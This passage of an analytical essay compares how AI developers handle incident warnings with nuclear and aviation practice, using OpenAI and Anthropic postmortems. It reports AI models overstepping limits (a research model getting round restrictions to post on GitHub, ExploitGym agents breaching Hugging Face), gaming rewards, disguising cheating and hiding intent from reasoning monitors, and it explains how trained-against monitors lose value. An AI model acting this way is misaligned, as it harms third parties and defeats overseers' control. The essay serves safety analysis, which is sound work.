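Many software companies avoid the split by making developers run the services they build, a practice that Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, described in 2006 as "you build it, you run it". Developers who respond to failures in their own services soon learn which of their assumptions were wrong. Good evidence on the practice is scarce. The 2025 report from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams, drew on nearly 5,000 respondents and linked the use of AI tools with faster delivery but less stable software. It did not compare teams that run their own services with teams that hand them over, and it relied on self-reports, so it can't establish causes. Developers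 would also find a plausible but wrong answer from an AI model much harder to notice than a crashed website.

### Where experience goes out of date

Service experience carries over best between similar designs, as John Downer argues for airliners, but a new AI model may differ from the last in ways nobody intended. As a warning, Kroll and colleagues cite Boeing, which told regulators that a system like MCAS had worked well on the KC-46 military tanker. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about.

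Anthropic's Risk Report gives four arguments that its current models are unlikely to have a severe, pervasive and undetected flaw in their aims. One draws on experience with earlier Claude models. The other three draw on experiments with deliberately bad training, the training that the current models received, and tests of those models. The report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Barkett and colleagues would accept earlier releases as precedent but not as proof, and would want new evidence for each generation. Anthropic's other three arguments partly provide that evidence.

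Many assumptions about AI safety are about what a model cannot do. These can become false quickly, with far less notice than engineers get when a river warms by a fraction of a degree each decade. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling out a crossing was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

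*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because the model, the software around it and its users' habits change. It recommends that every finding come with the assumptions behind it and lapse when one of them fails. Leveson asks designers for much the same. Anthropic's Risk Reports can describe the situation as it was 30 days before publication, and the next may come six months later, so the latest full report could be seven months out of date. The company promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

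Feakins and colleagues find a related weakness in AI safety cases. Engineers in other industries develop a safety case from the start of design until retirement, whereas AI researchers have mostly argued that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only part of the evidence for its safety. If an AI safety case begins at release, it may not record what the training team assumed, and without that record the monitoring team won't know what to check.

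Privacy further limits the evidence. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and their employers' secrets, and some business customers insist that the developer keep no record of their conversations. Staff cannot investigate patterns in data that the company has deleted. By April 2026 Anthropic had completed an internal study of how different data-retention rules could improve its safeguards. Nuclear engineers do not face this conflict between privacy and monitoring, because measurements such as river temperature are not private. Automated monitors reduce the need for people to read private conversations, but people still have to check whether the monitors are right.

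### Keeping some signals out of training

AI developers can use almost any measurement as a training target, but a monitor used this way may stop being informative. This gives them a reason to separate training from deployment monitoring that reactor designers do not have.

Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 test tasks and a monitor flags 80 of them. The developer then trains the model with a penalty for every flag. Afterwards the model cheats on 24 tasks, and the monitor flags four. Cheating has fallen by 76 per cent, but flags have fallen by 95 per cent because the monitor now catches only one case in six, down from four in five. A developer who judged by the flags alone would overestimate the improvement.

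In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that when they penalised a model for written reasoning that a monitor had flagged, the model could keep cheating without revealing its intention in that reasoning. People also learn to hide what gets them penalised, as staff at the car company Edgar Schein described probably did. America's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Barkett and colleagues recommend as a template for AI, keeps reports anonymous and assigns no fault, which gives pilots less reason to stay silent.

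A developer can train against some monitors and reserve others for measurement, so that the model isn't trained to satisfy the monitors used to assess it. It may also have to reject a training method that improves a model but makes it harder to monitor. According to Mathur, Anthropic now checks major algorithmic advances for this effect before using them in training.

Trainers should still get feedback from monitoring staff. If they learn that a model cheats on programming tasks, they may find that the tasks were badly written and rewarded cheating. They can then rewrite the tasks, which removes a cause of the behaviour without making the monitor a training target.

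The reserved monitor can still lose its value if trainers keep adjusting the model until it passes. Suppose a flawed model has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the trainers submit five flawed versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. Someone outside the training team should therefore keep the reserved monitor and count how many versions the trainers test against it.

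## What AI developers' incident reports show

In April 2025 OpenAI trained a new version of ChatGPT's model partly on users' ratings, and then relied on users' reactions to decide whether to release it. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of this fault and several later ones. Most of the accounts include enough dates to trace a fault from the first warning to the correction.

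### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update to GPT-4o added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

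An invented example shows how that can happen. A user describes a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have 10 per cent of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall (0.76 to 0.63), but at 40 per cent the flattering answer does (0.72 to 0.64). The change comes at about 29 per cent, so a developer could raise the weight of the ratings several times without seeing any harm.

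Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, though they worried more about its tone than about flattery. The company had no release test for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), although its behaviour specification discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

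OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update on 24 and 25 April. Besides flattering people, the model encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

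The user trial was a poor check on this fault because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also added to training. If users rate flattery highly, a flattering model will score well in both training and the trial. The testers were a more independent check, but much like Roger Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, they had a concern and no figures to support it.

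OpenAI called the release "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the measurements look good. The promise will be hardest to keep when testers object to a model that is very popular with users.

One of OpenAI's assumptions about its users had also become outdated. The company was seeing people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI already had researchers who studied emotional reliance on its models and knew what to look for, but it had not yet made their work part of the release tests.

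### Three faults in Claude

In early August 2025, some of Anthropic's users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual ones, and it did not open an investigation until late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate faults in the systems that run the models. None of the faults came from training, so the engineers responsible for the service had to correct them.

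The first fault began on 5 August, when 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between its servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. A conversation that had reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

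Suppose, for illustration, that users complain about 1 per cent of good answers and 5 per cent of bad ones. A service that gives 100,000 answers a day would receive 1,000 complaints if every answer were good. If 0.8 per cent of answers went wrong, it would receive 1,032, a rise nobody would notice. If 16 per cent went wrong, it would receive 1,640. More traffic would make the small rise easier to detect only if complaints were otherwise steady, but they also vary with news, new features and users' moods.

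Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's change, because such changes were routine. Engineers at a factory studied by Tyre and von Hippel had a similar problem when a measuring machine stopped working properly after colleagues made a plastic film slightly thinner.

On 25 August Anthropic introduced a second fault, a configuration error that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. It reversed the change on 2 September.

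The third fault had been present for longer. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that the system sometimes discarded the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed it because they believed they had corrected the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. The engineers knew why they had added the workaround, as a design authority should, but nobody knew about this other effect.

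Anthropic's tests missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Crews who work around a fault without reporting it hide it from designers in much the same way. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the answers people were complaining about. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on the live service and to build tools for investigating complaints while preserving users' privacy.

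AI developers can often correct a fault for everyone in a day, but this correction took two weeks. Anthropic first released the corrected routing on 4 September. The rollout was complete on the company's own service and Google's cloud on the 16th, and on Amazon's on the 18th. Anthropic had declared the incident resolved in a public notice, *Model output quality* (2025), on the 17th, the day before the rollout finished.

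### A model that kept trying

In 2026 OpenAI let some staff use a research model built to work unattended for long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept looking for another way. During one test, staff told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but a public benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour getting round the restrictions and then published its results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and went on to use it.

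OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to the model after several such incidents. The company had wrongly assumed that a blocked model would give up and that checking each action separately would be enough. A series of acceptable actions can add up to something nobody would approve.

OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions during long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then restored access for a limited number of staff. Feedback from use therefore changed the model's training as well as the filters around it.

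To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it could run. Rating this as minor because the command didn't run is uncomfortably close to how NASA treated foam that missed the orbiter.

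OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026 without dating the incidents or the pause, so outsiders cannot tell how long the first warning took to reach someone who could stop the model. According to the account, staff had regained access several weeks before publication. So at least part of the company probably knew by early July that a persistent model might not comply with a restriction.

### The Hugging Face incident

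Also on 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents (models that act through software tools) had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It relied on the isolated test environment to contain them, and on agents with an impossible task simply failing at it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one of the other 700.

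#### Warnings in May and June

The first message appeared on the board on 12 May 2026, during a training run. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and also saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the message board to move around the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

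On 4 July the agents' activity took down a shared software service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, closed the weaknesses they knew about, rebuilt the service and informed the company that makes the software. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of this response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and the responders had found it eight days earlier.

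The security staff had treated a problem with the models' behaviour as a software problem. They repaired the software competently, and rebuilding it happened to erase the message board. But the same models went back to the same tests, and by 8 July they had started another board. Ron Westrum's term "local repair" describes this well, as it did the new doors at Fukushima.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI wrote to it the next day as a worried customer. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to begin halting the tests. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI finally learned the agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so because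 of the attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July.

#### A warning that mattered to the trainers

The late-May observation should have interested the people training the model as much as the people guarding the network. The model behind most of the attack was trained while the earlier message board and the internet access were available. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to this model and found that agents had increasingly searched their surroundings for hidden files and other shortcuts, and that training had reinforced this. One agent earned a high reward for copying a program it was supposed to recreate. OpenAI thinks such rewards may have contributed to what the model did in July.

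An ignored warning therefore has a consequence for an AI developer that it would not have for a reactor's owner, because a model learns from a flawed training environment, while a heat exchanger does not learn from river water at 27 °C. If the environment rewards the model for exploiting a flaw, each further week of training can make the model more likely to look for other flaws, and repairing the environment will not remove what the model has already learned.

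#### What OpenAI changed

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It began to require monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol is a released model that had played a smaller part in the attack. Before July OpenAI had monitored many training runs and most internal coding work in this way, but not these tests.

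OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It had already improved these monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate probably overstates how well they would handle a new kind of incident.

The most useful change for the feedback loop puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that staff could not always tell before. If false alarms are common, though, responders will be under pressure to find an innocent explanation within the time limit.

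### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate what the agents had done. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the investigators' opening statement. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

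*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Within four hours, the agents had a way to produce the answer to any task. Most of what they did after that was meant to make their cheating look legitimate, because they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check how they had found each answer.

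This explains the agents' motive better than the idea that they were stealing answers, and it affects the remedy. Hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them, but rewarding a model for reporting that a task is impossible might have. OpenAI plans to do more of the latter.

The investigators could not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings. Their agreement covered the agents' behaviour, mainly from 7 to 13 July, and excluded the events of May and June, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The evidence about the late-May observation, the decision on 27 June and the leaders' ignorance in July therefore comes from OpenAI, and the outside investigation does not confirm it.

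Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong raised other objections. The investigators could not question the main model. They also had so little time that they relied heavily on OpenAI's models to read the transcripts, chiefly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In one case the AI analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. One reader argued that the investigation could not be independent, because OpenAI could redact the findings and decide whether to invite the investigators back. Another noted in the company's favour that it had let them return twice when the original two days were too short.

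The findings still have some value, although the objections about access are fair. Investigators who depend on goodwill may be reluctant to criticise, but these three listed what they had not examined. An air accident investigator could have asked why the staff on call let the run continue.

### Comparing the delays

| Fault | Starting point | First correction | Delay | Where the loop broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
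| GPT-4o: flattery | Release, 24 April 2025 | New instructions, 27 April | 3 days | Decision, before release |
| Claude: wrong servers | Fault began 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days | Interpretation |
| Claude: stray characters | Fault began 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days | Interpretation |
| Claude: compiler fault | Fault began 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | 9 to 18 days | Interpretation |
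| OpenAI's long-running model | Not dated | Not dated | Unknown | No break reported |
| Hugging Face incident | Team saw warning signs, late May 2026 | Tests stopped from 19 July | About 8 weeks | Report, interpretation and decision |

These delays are measured from different starting points. The GPT-4o figure starts at the release because OpenAI gives no date for the testers' doubts, which came earlier and would make the delay longer. The Claude figures start when each fault began, before anyone could have complained about it. The Hugging Face figure starts when a team first saw the problem, about two weeks after the first message on the board.

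Even the longest of these periods was much shorter than the 132 days between the two 737 MAX crashes, during which Boeing was still working on its software. But a fault in an AI model can affect far more people in a few days. The 737 MAX fleet had about 300 aircraft, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users the week OpenAI withdrew the update. In July 2026 the agents took only three days to get from a new message board to Hugging Face's servers, so a company that took a week to pass on a warning would have been too late. Stopping the run on 27 June would have come two weeks before the break-in.

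OpenAI corrected GPT-4o quickly partly because it could do so before understanding the fault. Everyone could see that the model's behaviour had changed, one release was the obvious likely cause, and the previous version was still available. Reactor owners can seldom return a plant to an earlier version in this way. Anthropic had three overlapping faults that did not come from a single release, so its engineers had to find the causes before they could reverse the right changes. In OpenAI's June incident, the responders had found the activity and the run it came from, and could have stopped the run without first explaining the activity.

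### What the companies' accounts leave out

Companies wrote all these accounts about themselves, though the METR investigation is a partial exception. They have reasons to present a fault as surprising and the remedy as thorough. Their admissions deserve more trust than their reassurances, because a company gains little by inventing a mistake. For example, OpenAI's statement that on-call staff let the run continue is more credible than its claim that the new monitors would have worked.

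Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. She found its report less technical than Hugging Face's July report, which included code and evidence from its own systems. Readers can at least compare the two reports, whereas only Anthropic could describe what went wrong inside its servers.

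The companies also seldom identify the teams involved. OpenAI refers to "an internal team" in May and to "leaders" in July. If the team in May was responsible for training, the trainers had the warning and did not pass it on. If it was a monitoring team, the warning may not have reached the training team. These possibilities call for different remedies, but it is unclear from the published accounts which is true. OpenAI is similarly vague about who decided to release GPT-4o, writing only that "we" did. The inquiry into Three Mile Island, by contrast, could name the engineers who gave the warnings and the department where the warnings stalled.

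Incident reports leave out faults that nobody has noticed, which makes the delays in finding faults look shorter than they are. Suppose a developer introduces ten faults on the same day. Staff find six of them after an average of ten days and the other four after 200 days. A report written after a month would give an average delay of ten days, although the average for all ten faults is 86 days.

In every case described here, outsiders had seen some sign of trouble before the company published its account. Users complained about GPT-4o and Claude, Hugging Face announced that it had been breached, and the long-running model had posted its work on a public site. Companies may be less inclined to write about faults that outsiders never saw. Legal duties only partly address this, because the deadlines in the European code of practice start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved,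 and OpenAI did not make the connection until a week after the attack had ended.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after one company's disclosure, both Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during testing. This resembles the rise in design errors found at American nuclear plants after 1995, when owners started looking for them, though the disclosures alone cannot show what prompted them.

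Axios also reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident and that other states have asked the company to preserve its internal documents. Those documents might show who saw the message board in May, whom they told, and what the staff on call knew on 27 June.
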